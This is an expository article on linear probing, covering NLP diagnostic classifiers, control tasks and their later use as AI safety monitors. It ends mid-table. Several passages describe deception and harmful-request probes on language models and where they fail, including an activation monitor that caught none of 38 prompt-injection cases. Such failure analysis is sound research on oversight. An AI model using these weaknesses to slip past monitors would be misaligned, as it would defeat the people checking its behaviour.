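# From Diagnostic Classifiers to Safety Probes: How Linear Probing Passed from Linguistics to AI Safety

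## What a probe is and what its accuracy can show

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict a property of the network's input or behaviour. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe predicts the property well on examples outside its training data, the researchers conclude that the activations carry information about that property. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) used probes to study what their networks encode about grammar, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or which word is the subject of a sentence. Computer vision researchers proposed the same idea in 2016. Since 2022, AI safety researchers have trained probes to detect falsehood, deception and harmful requests in large language models.

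The basic method has changed little in that time, but its purpose has changed. A linguist trains a probe to learn about the network, whereas a company may run one as an alarm to decide whether to stop a particular response. Much of the difficulty in interpreting probe results comes from people quoting the same accuracy figure for both purposes.

### Layers, token positions and activations

A language model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token position. A probe takes these new vectors, called activations (or hidden states in older papers), as its input.

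Most current language models are transformers, an architecture whose computation Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a running sum. Leaving out some rescaling, layer l takes the vector h from the layer before it and adds two things:

h_l = h_(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

In each transformer layer, attention brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each position separately. Because of attention, the vector at the last token of a text can hold information about everything before it, so researchers who want one classification per text often probe that position. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses the last token of the model's response, at every layer in turn.

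A probe's accuracy depends a good deal on which layer it reads. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found that their deception probes were right about half the time in early layers, which is chance, did best in the middle layers and declined slightly after that. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means comparing the candidate layers on portions of data held back from training. Choosing the best of 80 layers on the test data would inflate the reported accuracy, because the top score would be partly luck.

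A probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens it reads. For a text of S tokens, one layer produces S vectors of length D, and McKenzie and colleagues compared several ways of reducing these to one score. Probes that read only the last token were consistently poor at recognising conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Probes that averaged over all tokens, with or without learned weights, did better, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole of it.

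### The probe itself

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, is the source of the standard notation. The original model f maps an input x to an output y. For example, it might take a film review and return "positive" or "negative". The activation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, which may have no obvious connection to the model's own task, such as the part of speech of each word. The model f is trained on a dataset that pairs inputs with y, and the probe g is trained and tested on a second dataset that pairs inputs with z.

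Researchers train f and then freeze it, so that training the probe changes only the probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare their probes to thermometers and block the error signal that would otherwise flow back from the probe and change the network. Without the freeze, f could learn the property from the probing data, and a good score would no longer be evidence that f had already encoded it.

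The commonest probe for a yes-or-no property is logistic regression. Write h for the activation, with entries h₁ to h_d. The probe has one weight per entry and a constant b:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The score s can be any number, and the second formula converts it into a probability p between 0 and 1, with s = 0 giving p = 0.5. Training adjusts w and b to make −log p small where the property is present and −log(1 − p) small where it is absent. As Alain and Bengio point out, this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. For a property with many values, such as part of speech, the probe has a separate set of weights for each value and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

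Suppose a network has activations of only two entries, and that training on other sentences has produced a probe for past tense with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Here are six test sentences, with invented activations:

| Sentence | Past tense? | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Score 2h₁ − h₂ − 1 | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They sang | yes | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |
| She walked | yes | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
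| He left | yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 |
| He leaves | no | (2, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| They sing | no | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| She walks | no | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |

With the threshold at 0, the probe classifies five of the six sentences correctly and wrongly marks "He leaves" as past tense. The line 2h₁ − h₂ = 1 divides the plane, and the probe assigns one label to each side. In a real network the space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. A probe trained on these six sentences could have classified them all correctly, with w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5, which is why probes are tested on sentences they were not trained on.

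Some arrangements defeat any linear probe. Let the property hold at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the scores of the first pair add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores of the second pair. One sum would have to be positive and the other negative, so no line can do the job. An MLP probe can. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the version with one hidden layer, leaving out the constants, as

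probabilities = softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁h))

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. In the four-point case, two hidden units are enough: ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and ReLU(h₂ − h₁). Their sum is 1 at the points that have the property and 0 at the others.

The MLP probe succeeds here because it compares the two entries itself, so it is unclear how much of its success is due to the activation. Hewitt and Liang argued more generally that if the activations preserve the input without loss, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They proposed control tasks, in which the labels are random, to measure how much a probe can do by memorising.

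### From scores to alarms

Accuracy is the natural measure when the classes are about equally common. It is a poor one for rare events. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Safety researchers therefore usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Let S⁺ be the score of a random positive case and S⁻ that of a random negative one. Then, in the form that Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives,

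AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

The six sentences form nine pairs of one past-tense and one present-tense sentence. The past-tense sentence scores higher in eight of them, and "He left" ties with "He leaves" in the ninth. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 8.5/9, or 0.94. Random scores would average 0.5.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but anyone running a probe has to choose a threshold. An operator first decides how many false alarms are tolerable, then measures the share of bad cases the probe catches at that setting. This measure is called the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. In the tense example, if no false alarms are acceptable, the threshold has to rise to 1, with only scores above it raising an alarm, and the probe catches two of the three positive cases.

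A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no harmful requests at a low false-positive rate. If 100 harmful requests all score 5, and of 1,000 harmless requests 980 score 0 and 20 score 9, the AUROC is 0.98. But a 1% limit on false positives allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold must be above 9, and the detector misses every harmful request.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases at a given threshold. In Gao's test on high-stakes user requests, a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the positive cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an AI agent retrieves, an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 positive cases. Gao calculated that AUROC over single attempts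 but set the threshold on cases of ten attempts each, which accounts for at least part of the gap between the AUROC and the detection rate. The test plan also required 40 positive cases, two more than the test had.

McKenzie and colleagues report that their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate. In a service that receives a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, a detector with those rates would catch about 43 of the dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That may be fine if an alarm only sends the request to a slower, more careful check, but it would be intolerable if every alarm cut off a user.

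### Readable, used, detectable

A high probe score can support at least three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the property can be read from the activation, that the model uses the property, and that the probe will detect it in new cases.

Readability is the most modest of them, and the one that a probing experiment tests directly, but an accuracy figure alone does not establish it. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what a classifier would score by always guessing the most common label, and on what the same probe scores on a network with random weights, since a probe can decode a surprising amount even from random features. A low score does not prove that the information is absent, because the probe may be too weak to extract it.

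The activation is computed only from the input, so, as Gao shows formally, it cannot contain any information about the property that the complete input lacks. An ideal classifier with the full text would do at least as well as any probe. A successful linear probe is therefore a finding about format. It shows that the network has put the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up, which can save a great deal of computing.

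A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Belinkov attributes this to the set-up, in which researchers train f and g separately and don't involve the model's own task once they have the activations. The literature on what counts as a representation makes the same distinction. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding proposed in 2023 that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it and the system uses that information for its task.

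To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to alter the activations and observe the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with an image model trained to count simple shapes. In the final layers, probes could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches that contained objects. Yet replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but the same replacement did change the answer. A probe can therefore find information that doesn't affect the output and largely miss information that does.

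That result came from a small model given images of black squares and rectangles, but Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a comparable mismatch in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements, and broke the model's activations down into thousands of components. Only about 12% of the components most closely aligned with the probe were also among the components to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing shared components flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing components important only to the probe flipped 6%. The difference was smaller on a held-out half of the data, at 12% against 9%, so the evidence that shared components matter more looks stronger than the evidence for how much more.

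A probe can work as a detector even if the model does not use the information the probe reads. Barez and colleagues defend safety probes on this ground, since a filter has to flag deceptive intent but does not have to explain the mechanism behind it. But the same survey lists evaluating alignment or safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of a probe. The two statements are compatible if one distinguishes flagging a response for a closer look from declaring a model safe because the probe flagged nothing.

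A detector needs evidence from the conditions in which it will run. A probe may have learned to recognise a topic or phrase that accompanied deception in its training data, and it will fail where the two don't occur together. Only tests on data from other sources can reveal this. The operator must also set the threshold before looking at the test results, and needs enough harmless cases to set it. If the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases, it will be too low to keep the false alarm rate to 5% when none of those cases falls in the top 5% of harmless scores. The chance of that is 0.95 to the power m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. Gao adds that false alarms have to be counted per task. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate that makes ten independent checks during each harmless task will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of those tasks.

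By the time safety researchers took up probes in 2022, NLP researchers had spent several years arguing over what a probe's score means, and Belinkov had collected the objections in one place. Did safety researchers take the method from linguistic probing, or did they come to it another way? Whether they learned from those objections matters more in practice. They may have adopted the classifier without the controls that NLP researchers had learned to run with it, and without NLP researchers' caution about inferring what a model does from what a probe can read.

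## 2015 to 2019: classifiers trained on word vectors, recurrent networks, image models and BERT

In 2015, NLP systems usually began by replacing each word with a vector. Programs such as word2vec learned these vectors, called word embeddings, from large amounts of text by adjusting each word's vector to better predict the words around it. As a result, words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Researchers mostly evaluated embeddings by comparing them with human judgments of which words are similar, or by using them in a larger system and measuring how much it improved at its own task, called a downstream task.

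A downstream score helps a developer choose between embeddings, but it doesn't show what they contain. *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015) gives the example of parsers, programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure. Embeddings had improved one parser by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, or by up to four points when it had no part-of-speech information. The larger gain suggests that the embeddings supplied some of the missing grammatical information, but the score could not show which.

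### Word vectors

Köhn trained linear classifiers to predict seven grammatical properties of a word from its vector alone. The properties were the word's part of speech, gender, case, number and tense, its grammatical relation to its head (the word it depends on), and the head's part of speech. Köhn tested six kinds of embedding in seven languages, including Basque and Swedish, leaving out any property that the language or its dataset did not mark.

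The classifier computes one weighted sum for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. If two vectors both score highest as nouns, so does every point on the straight line between them, because its score for each class is a mixture of the two vectors' scores in the same proportions. The vectors labelled as nouns therefore fill a single convex region, with no holes or separate parts. High accuracy means that the embedding method has placed the words of each class in one part of the space, which is a stronger finding than that some classifier can tell them apart.

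Köhn compared each accuracy with a lower reference point, from always guessing the most common class, and an upper one, from giving each word its own most frequent class. An embedding has only one vector for "put", so no classifier can tell from it whether the word is present or past tense in a particular sentence. The better embeddings came close to the upper reference point on every task. Classifiers predicted part of speech easily and also did well on tense, number, gender and case, though guessing the most common class was already fairly accurate for some of these.

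How researchers read the vectors affected their conclusions. Bansal and colleagues had earlier sorted word vectors into 1,000 clusters without labels, then assigned a part of speech to each cluster. Their accuracy was 85.8% for embeddings trained on nearby words and 81.1% for embeddings trained on a wider context. Köhn's linear classifier scored 94.4% on both. Köhn suggests that the clustering may have discarded information, in which case it created the apparent difference between the embeddings.

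At the same conference, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) presented *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*. They used word2vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities to predict facts recorded in Freebase, an online database, with logistic regression. The countries had 707 numeric attributes, such as fertility rate in a given year, and 247 yes-or-no attributes, such as membership of the World Bank. The researchers tested the classifier on countries left out of training.

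Gupta and colleagues' results show why raw accuracy needs a baseline. The classifier was 99% accurate on the yes-or-no attributes of cities, but a baseline that always guessed each attribute's most common value reached 97%, because most cities lack most of the attributes. For countries, the classifier reached 90% and the baseline 86%. To estimate an upper limit, they trained the same classifier on the Freebase attributes themselves, and it reached 96% for countries. Overall, using the word vectors reduced error by about 30% relative to the baseline.

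The classifier did worse than its baseline at predicting a country's numeric ISO code, which is roughly alphabetical and has no bearing on how people write about the country. It predicted international calling codes very well, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the codes' correlation with geography. Codes beginning with 2 are mostly African, and codes beginning with 4 belong to western and northern Europe. The vectors probably encode where a country is, and the classifier learned to turn location into a calling code. A probe can therefore predict one property by using another that is correlated with it.

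### From words to sentences

In 2016 researchers began to probe networks that process whole sentences. Shi, Padhi and Knight, in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, studied a neural translation system in which an encoder turns the source sentence into vectors and a decoder produces the translation from them. Older translation systems often had grammatical analysis built in, but this one was trained only on sentences paired with their translations, so Shi and colleagues asked whether its encoder had learned grammar as a by-product. Among other things, they trained logistic regression to predict a sentence's tense and the sequence of its main phrases from the encoder's vectors.

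Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik used classification accuracy in the same year to test what semantic information could be extracted from sentence vectors. The most careful of these early studies about its own results was Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They objected that the usual way of comparing sentence vectors, by their scores on tasks such as sentiment classification, was too coarse and did not lead to general conclusions. They trained MLP probes with one hidden layer to predict three simple facts:

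- which of eight ranges the sentence's length falls into
- whether a given word occurs in the sentence
- which of two given words comes first

They compared two ways of making a sentence vector. The first averaged the vectors of the words, which discards their order. The second used an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word and updates its hidden state at each step. They trained the LSTM as an autoencoder, in which a decoder had to reproduce the sentence from the encoder's final state.

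The LSTM vectors scored up to 87% on length and 91% on word order. But the averages also scored up to 65% on length, where always guessing the most common range would score 20%, and 70% on word order, where chance is 50%. Averaging discards the number of words and their order, so Adi and colleagues looked for the source of the averages' scores.

To test how the probe predicted sentence length, Adi and colleagues replaced every word in every sentence with a random one. Accuracy hardly fell, so the probe was not recognising words that are typical of long sentences. The explanation lies in the magnitude of the average word vector. If word vectors point in independent directions around zero, they partly cancel out, and the average of n of them has an expected squared magnitude proportional to 1/n. The average for a 20-word sentence would then have about half the magnitude of the average for a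 5-word sentence. Real words are not independent, but they found that the average vector did shrink as sentences grew longer.

The word-order probe did almost as well when given only the two words, and adding the averaged sentence vector improved accuracy by about three points. The probe had mostly learned which words tend to come first in English. With the LSTM, removing the sentence vector caused a large drop in accuracy, which is good evidence that the LSTM vector encodes word order.

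They also prevented a similar problem from affecting their results. To train the probe for word content, they needed words that did not occur in the sentence as negative examples. When they drew these at random from the whole corpus, the probe tended to memorise certain words as "present" and others as "absent", ignoring the sentence vector. They therefore used only words that occurred as positive examples elsewhere in the data. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang built a general test for this kind of memorising.

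### Ten probing tasks

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, turned these scattered experiments into a benchmark of ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. They pointed out that a system can do well on a downstream task by using a shortcut. In one test of whether one sentence follows from another, a system could get good accuracy just by checking for negation words. A simple probing task is easier to check for such shortcuts.

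They tested three network architectures with seven kinds of training and with random weights. The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes on one architecture, a bidirectional LSTM, before training and after training it to translate English into French. It also gives the accuracy from guessing the most common class and from averaging word vectors.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Commonest class | Averaged word vectors | Untrained network | Translation network |
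|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | which of six length ranges applies | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Word content | which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Tree depth | how deep the sentence's grammatical tree goes | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Top constituents | the sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Bigram shift | whether two neighbouring words are in the wrong order | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
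| Tense | whether the main verb is present or past | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject number | whether the subject is singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Object number | whether the object is singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| Semantic odd man out | whether one noun or verb is an intruder | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Coordination inversion | whether two joined clauses are in reverse order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

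On tense, the translation network scores almost 40 points above chance but only 0.3 points above the untrained network. Training on translation raised scores by 6.8 to 10.1 points on length, main phrases, object number and clause order. It did not help on the intruder task, and it made the words of the sentence much harder to recover.

A network with random weights does well partly because its input was pretrained word vectors, which already contained information about tense and number. Redundancy in language also helps. Conneau and colleagues made sure that no main verb form in the tense test had been a main verb form in training, but in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a probe could do well by using the tense of those verbs. The comparison with a random network therefore measures what training the encoder added, excluding the information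 already in the word vectors.

The result on the intruder task is harder to explain, because neither word vectors nor word positions should help much. Conneau and colleagues compared the untrained network's errors with those of human judges on the same sentences. People called 62% of the sentences unaltered, when only 48% were. The probe on the untrained network called 83% of them altered, including ordinary ones, for no reason that the researchers could identify. A probe can evidently reach 73% accuracy while judging sentences very differently from people, whose judgment the task is meant to capture.

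An automatic parser produced the labels for several tasks, and it made enough errors that Conneau and colleagues put the highest reasonable accuracy for tense at 85%. Several probes exceeded that limit. The clearest case was a network they had trained to reproduce the same parser's output. It scored above the limit for main phrases, tense and both number tasks, presumably because it had also learned the parser's mistakes.

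The study also explained more specifically why downstream scores had been insufficient. Networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did best on downstream tasks, but networks trained on translation did better on most of the linguistic probes. Word content was the only one of the ten probing tasks whose scores rose with scores on every downstream task. At least for the networks of 2018, good downstream scores depended heavily on preserving which words were in the sentence, and could be a poor measure of how well the networks captured grammar.

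Conneau and colleagues used MLP probes for nine of the tasks, then repeated the experiments with logistic regression and found that most scores were close. For the translation network in the table, the MLP scored more than three points higher on only three tasks: tree depth, intruders and clause order. They concluded that a linear probe can extract most of these properties. Averaged word vectors were an exception, as an MLP probe predicted sentence length from them with 66.6% accuracy and a linear probe with 54.8%. This fits the earlier finding about length, because the length of a vector is not a weighted sum of its entries and a linear probe would have difficulty reading it.

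### A thermometer at every layer

In 2016, Alain and Bengio proposed the same method in computer vision, apparently independently. They name a 2011 analysis of neural networks as sharing some of their idea, but cite none of the NLP studies described above. The Amsterdam researchers who introduced diagnostic classifiers at a workshop that year cite Adi and colleagues but not Alain and Bengio in their later, longer paper. Belinkov also describes the vision proposal as concurrent. The idea could still have spread through conversation, but the two groups were asking different questions.

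Alain and Bengio wanted to know how a network's layers gradually solve the task it was trained for. They attached one linear classifier to each layer k,

p_k = softmax(W_k h_k + b_k)

where h_k holds the layer's activations and W_k and b_k are the probe's own weights. Each probe predicts the same categories as the network itself, so for an image classifier the probe at every layer tries to name the object in the picture. Each probe is convex to train and leaves the network unchanged, so the researchers could take readings at every layer at once, like thermometers in different parts of a building.

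Alain and Bengio wanted to explain why probes improve with depth even though no layer can add information about the image. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is the amount of information that two variables share. Here X is the image, Y is one layer's output and Z is the next layer's. The probes improve because the layers put the information into a format that a linear classifier can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same image printed as raw computer code, which contains all the information but would not help a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

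Alain and Bengio's main experiment used ResNet-50, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Probe error was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first of 16 blocks of layers and 0.31 after the last. It fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose from 0.76 to 0.77. Alain and Bengio were surprised that the error fell so smoothly, because training had directly required only the final layer to make the categories linearly separable.

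Some of the fall in error may be due to how they prepared the activations. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel (a grid of values for one visual feature) over the whole image, so the probes on the early blocks had 256 inputs and those on the last blocks had 2,048. The input image has only three colour channels. If they averaged these too, the probe there, which had an error of 0.99, had to recognise objects from three average colours. But error also fell steadily, from 0.77 to 0.51, over six successive blocks that all have 1,024 channels, and the number of inputs cannot explain that part of the fall.

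In a smaller experiment that mattered just as much for later work, Alain and Bengio ran their probes on a small, untrained network using the MNIST handwritten digits. A linear probe on the raw pixels misclassified about 8% of the digits, while a probe on the output of the random layers misclassified about 2%. Most of the improvement came from the first ReLU. Random combinations of pixels followed by a ReLU give a linear classifier many new nonlinear features, some of which happen to be useful. An accurate probe on a middle layer therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned anything.

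Probes could also find faults that did not show in the network's score. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, a depth at which training would normally fail, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half. The network then trained successfully, but probes showed that the first 64 layers still carried no useful signal and that only the second half contributed to the result.

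Alain and Bengio warned that a probe may memorise its training images if it reads a layer with millions of activations, as some layers in large image networks have. Other researchers had just shown that large networks could fit random labels on ImageNet, and Alain and Bengio wrote that a probe that did the same would give meaningless readings. They also thought it premature to use probes with several layers, partly because training them is no longer a convex problem. They noted that a probe need not predict the network's own categories and could test whether a layer contains information about any factor. NLP researchers were already using probes in that way.

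### Testing which procedure a network follows

The Amsterdam group used probes to choose between explanations of how a network works. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) extended the group's 2016 workshop paper with a study of networks that do arithmetic. The networks process an artificial language whose sentences consist of whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets. The meaning of a sentence is its numerical value. Like English, the language has phrases inside phrases, but it has no ambiguity or irregular verbs.

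They trained 20 small recurrent networks of the gated recurrent unit (GRU) type, each with a hidden state of only 15 numbers. Each network read an expression one symbol at a time and had to give its value at the end. The best network handled expressions of nine numbers well, though it had seen none with more than seven in training.

A network reading from left to right can calculate such a value in at least two ways. In the recursive strategy, it works out each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, the network stores the result so far and starts again from zero, and when the bracket closes, it combines the two results. In the cumulative strategy, the network keeps a single running total and adds or subtracts each number immediately. It must also store which minus signs currently apply, since a minus before a bracket reverses the signs within it.

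Take the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), whose value is −1. The two strategies hold the following results at each point:

| Symbol just read | Recursive strategy | Cumulative strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| bracket closing after 7 | 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 |

After "three", one strategy has −1 and the other 6, but both end with the right answer, so the network's output is not enough to tell which one it uses. Hupkes and colleagues therefore calculated the values each strategy would produce at every step of many expressions, and trained a diagnostic classifier to predict them from the hidden state. They used a linear model because a more complicated one might have done the arithmetic itself instead of reading out a result the network had already computed.

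The classifier's predictions on 5,000 nine-number expressions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another classifier predicted whether the cumulative strategy would add or subtract the next number, with 93% accuracy on expressions of that length. The researchers concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy.

This test was better designed than checking whether a single property can be decoded, because the two hypotheses made different predictions about the same hidden states and were tested with the same kind of probe. A probe powerful enough to compute one set of values itself, rather than read it from the states, might well have computed the other too. But the test compares only two candidates, and the states of a network that follows neither exactly could still correlate better with one of them.

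One sign of this was that the decoded values drifted smoothly, while the cumulative values change abruptly and then often stay the same for several symbols. Another was the poor fit for expressions whose brackets pile up on the right, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))), which the cumulative strategy does not explain. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the network combines information more gradually than the cumulative strategy does. Testing whether the network used the decoded values at all would require changing them, as Giulianelli and colleagues did in a language model the following year.

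Their paper also shows the advantage of probes over the older practice of looking at individual units. Two of the 15 units changed sharply when the cumulative strategy switched from adding to subtracting, but the network's output layer hardly used one of them. Such observations were suggestive but hard to quantify, and inspecting units one by one would be impractical in a network with thousands of them. A linear probe can pick up information spread over many units, and researchers can measure its accuracy over thousands of examples.

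### ELMo and BERT

In 2018 NLP moved from fixed word vectors to contextual ones. ELMo, built from LSTMs, and BERT, a transformer, train on large amounts of text and give each word a vector that depends on its sentence. The word "put" no longer has one vector for all its uses, so the upper limit that Köhn had calculated no longer applies. These models also have multiple layers, each with its own vectors, so researchers could now study what each layer represents.

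*Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2019) held the architecture fixed and compared seven pretraining tasks on nine probing tasks about small words such as prepositions, "not" and "but". One probing task included the altered sentence "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh", which is grammatical in form but odd, because "but" needs a contrast. Human annotators checked the labels, so the probes avoided learning a parser's errors. Predicting the next word, the training task of ELMo, gave the best results on average, but no pretraining task was best on every probe, and training on inference between sentences helped most with negation.

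Tenney and colleagues introduced edge probing in 2019 to study relations between parts of a sentence. An edge probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label for them. In "Mary sent the letter", it might receive the vectors for "sent" and "the letter" and have to predict that the letter is what was sent. Because the probe received only those vectors, the researchers could test whether they already contained the necessary information from the rest of the sentence. Contextual vectors improved on fixed ones mainly in tasks about syntax, and less in tasks about meaning.

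In the same year, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of several models. In recurrent models such as ELMo, the lower layers were the most useful across tasks, and the higher layers were more specialised for the model's own training task. In transformers such as BERT, the best layer tended to be in the middle. Neither pattern matched the steady improvement with depth that Alain and Bengio had found in image models. This is not surprising, because Alain and Bengio's probes predicted what the model was trained to predict, whereas Liu and colleagues' probes predicted grammar.

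Also in 2019, Hewitt and Manning published the structural probe, which looks for a whole grammatical tree at once. In a dependency tree, each word except the main one attaches to another word. In "The dog chased the cat", "dog" and "cat" attach to "chased", and each "the" attaches to its noun. The distance between two words is the number of links between them: one from "dog" to "chased", two from "dog" to "cat", and three from "dog" to the second "the". The structural probe learns a matrix B, the same for all sentences, and defines the distance between words i and j as

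d(i, j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Here h_i and h_j are the two words' activations. B turns their difference into a new vector, and the formula sums the squares of that vector's entries. Training adjusts B to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the number of links between the words in trees drawn up by linguists. For a new sentence, researchers can connect the words into the tree with the smallest total distance and compare it with the correct tree.

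The probe rests on the same reasoning as a linear probe, although it does not classify anything. The matrix B can only stretch, rotate or discard directions in the activation space, so it would be hard to get a tree from vectors that held only a list of words. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT, but not for their baselines, which included a network with random weights.

By 2019 researchers shared several common practices, though few studies followed all of them. Researchers usually probed every layer and reported how accuracy changed with depth. Many preferred linear probes, for the reasons given by Alain and Bengio and by Hupkes and colleagues. Adi and colleagues, however, had used an MLP. Some researchers argued that the choice made little difference, because more complex probes scored higher but usually ranked the networks in the same order. Belinkov calls this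 evidence somewhat anecdotal and notes that the ranking can change when researchers measure selectivity instead of accuracy.

A growing number of probing studies also compared their results with those from a network with random weights. This comparison shows how much of a probe's score comes from training the network and how much comes from the network's architecture and inputs. It doesn't show how much the probe learns from its own labelled examples. With either network, a probe with enough capacity might memorise which words are nouns and use the vectors only to recognise the words.

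## 2019 to 2020: control tasks and selectivity

In November 2019, at a conference in Hong Kong, Hewitt and Liang presented control tasks to address a problem with probing. If activations preserve the whole input, a strong enough probe can learn any task from them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a Stanford NLP blog post about the work, compares this to training a classifier to name the objects in a camera's pictures, which wouldn't show that the camera had learned to recognise objects.

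The post also describes an invented language with three parts of speech, and a network whose activations separate the language's words into only two groups. A probe that has memorised each word's class can still tell all three apart, so it scores highly even though the network doesn't distinguish them.

### Building a control task

A word type is a word in the abstract, and each occurrence of it in a text is a word token. "The cat ran after the dog" has six word tokens but five word types, because "the" occurs twice. Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that marks every word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and built the control task in three steps:

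1. For each word type in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with each tag about as likely as it is in real text.
2. Give every token of that type the tag drawn for it, whatever its role in the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same design, on the same activations, to predict these labels.

Suppose the training text contains "The dog ran" and "The cat slept after dinner", and the test sentence is "The cat ran after the dog". Its labels might be:

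| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | adverb |
| cat | noun | preposition |
| ran | verb | noun |
| after | preposition | verb |
| the | determiner | adverb |
| dog | noun | adjective |

The probe was not trained on this sentence, but it was trained on all five word types, each with the same random label as here. If it can identify the words from their activations, it can get all six labels right. Testing on held-out sentences, the usual protection against memorising, therefore doesn't work here, and it doesn't work on the real task either. A probe could learn that "cat" is a noun and that "dog" is a noun as two unconnected facts, and it would label the sentence correctly even if the activations encoded nothing that nouns have in common.

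A control task must meet two requirements, which Hewitt and Liang call structure and randomness. Structure means that every occurrence of a word type has the same label. If each token had a fresh random label instead, nothing a probe learned in training would apply to the test text, and all probes would score at chance. Randomness means that the label of each type is drawn independently of the others. If the labels followed a pattern, such as one label for common words and another for rare ones, the network might already have encoded that pattern.

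On the control task, a probe can only guess the label of a word type that did not occur in training. The highest possible score is therefore the share of test tokens whose type did occur in training, plus a few correct guesses. On the real task, a probe can do better with a new word, because the word's activation may resemble those of nouns that occurred in training.

### What the probes scored

Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on the first LSTM layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 training sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the percentages on held-out sentences:

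| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
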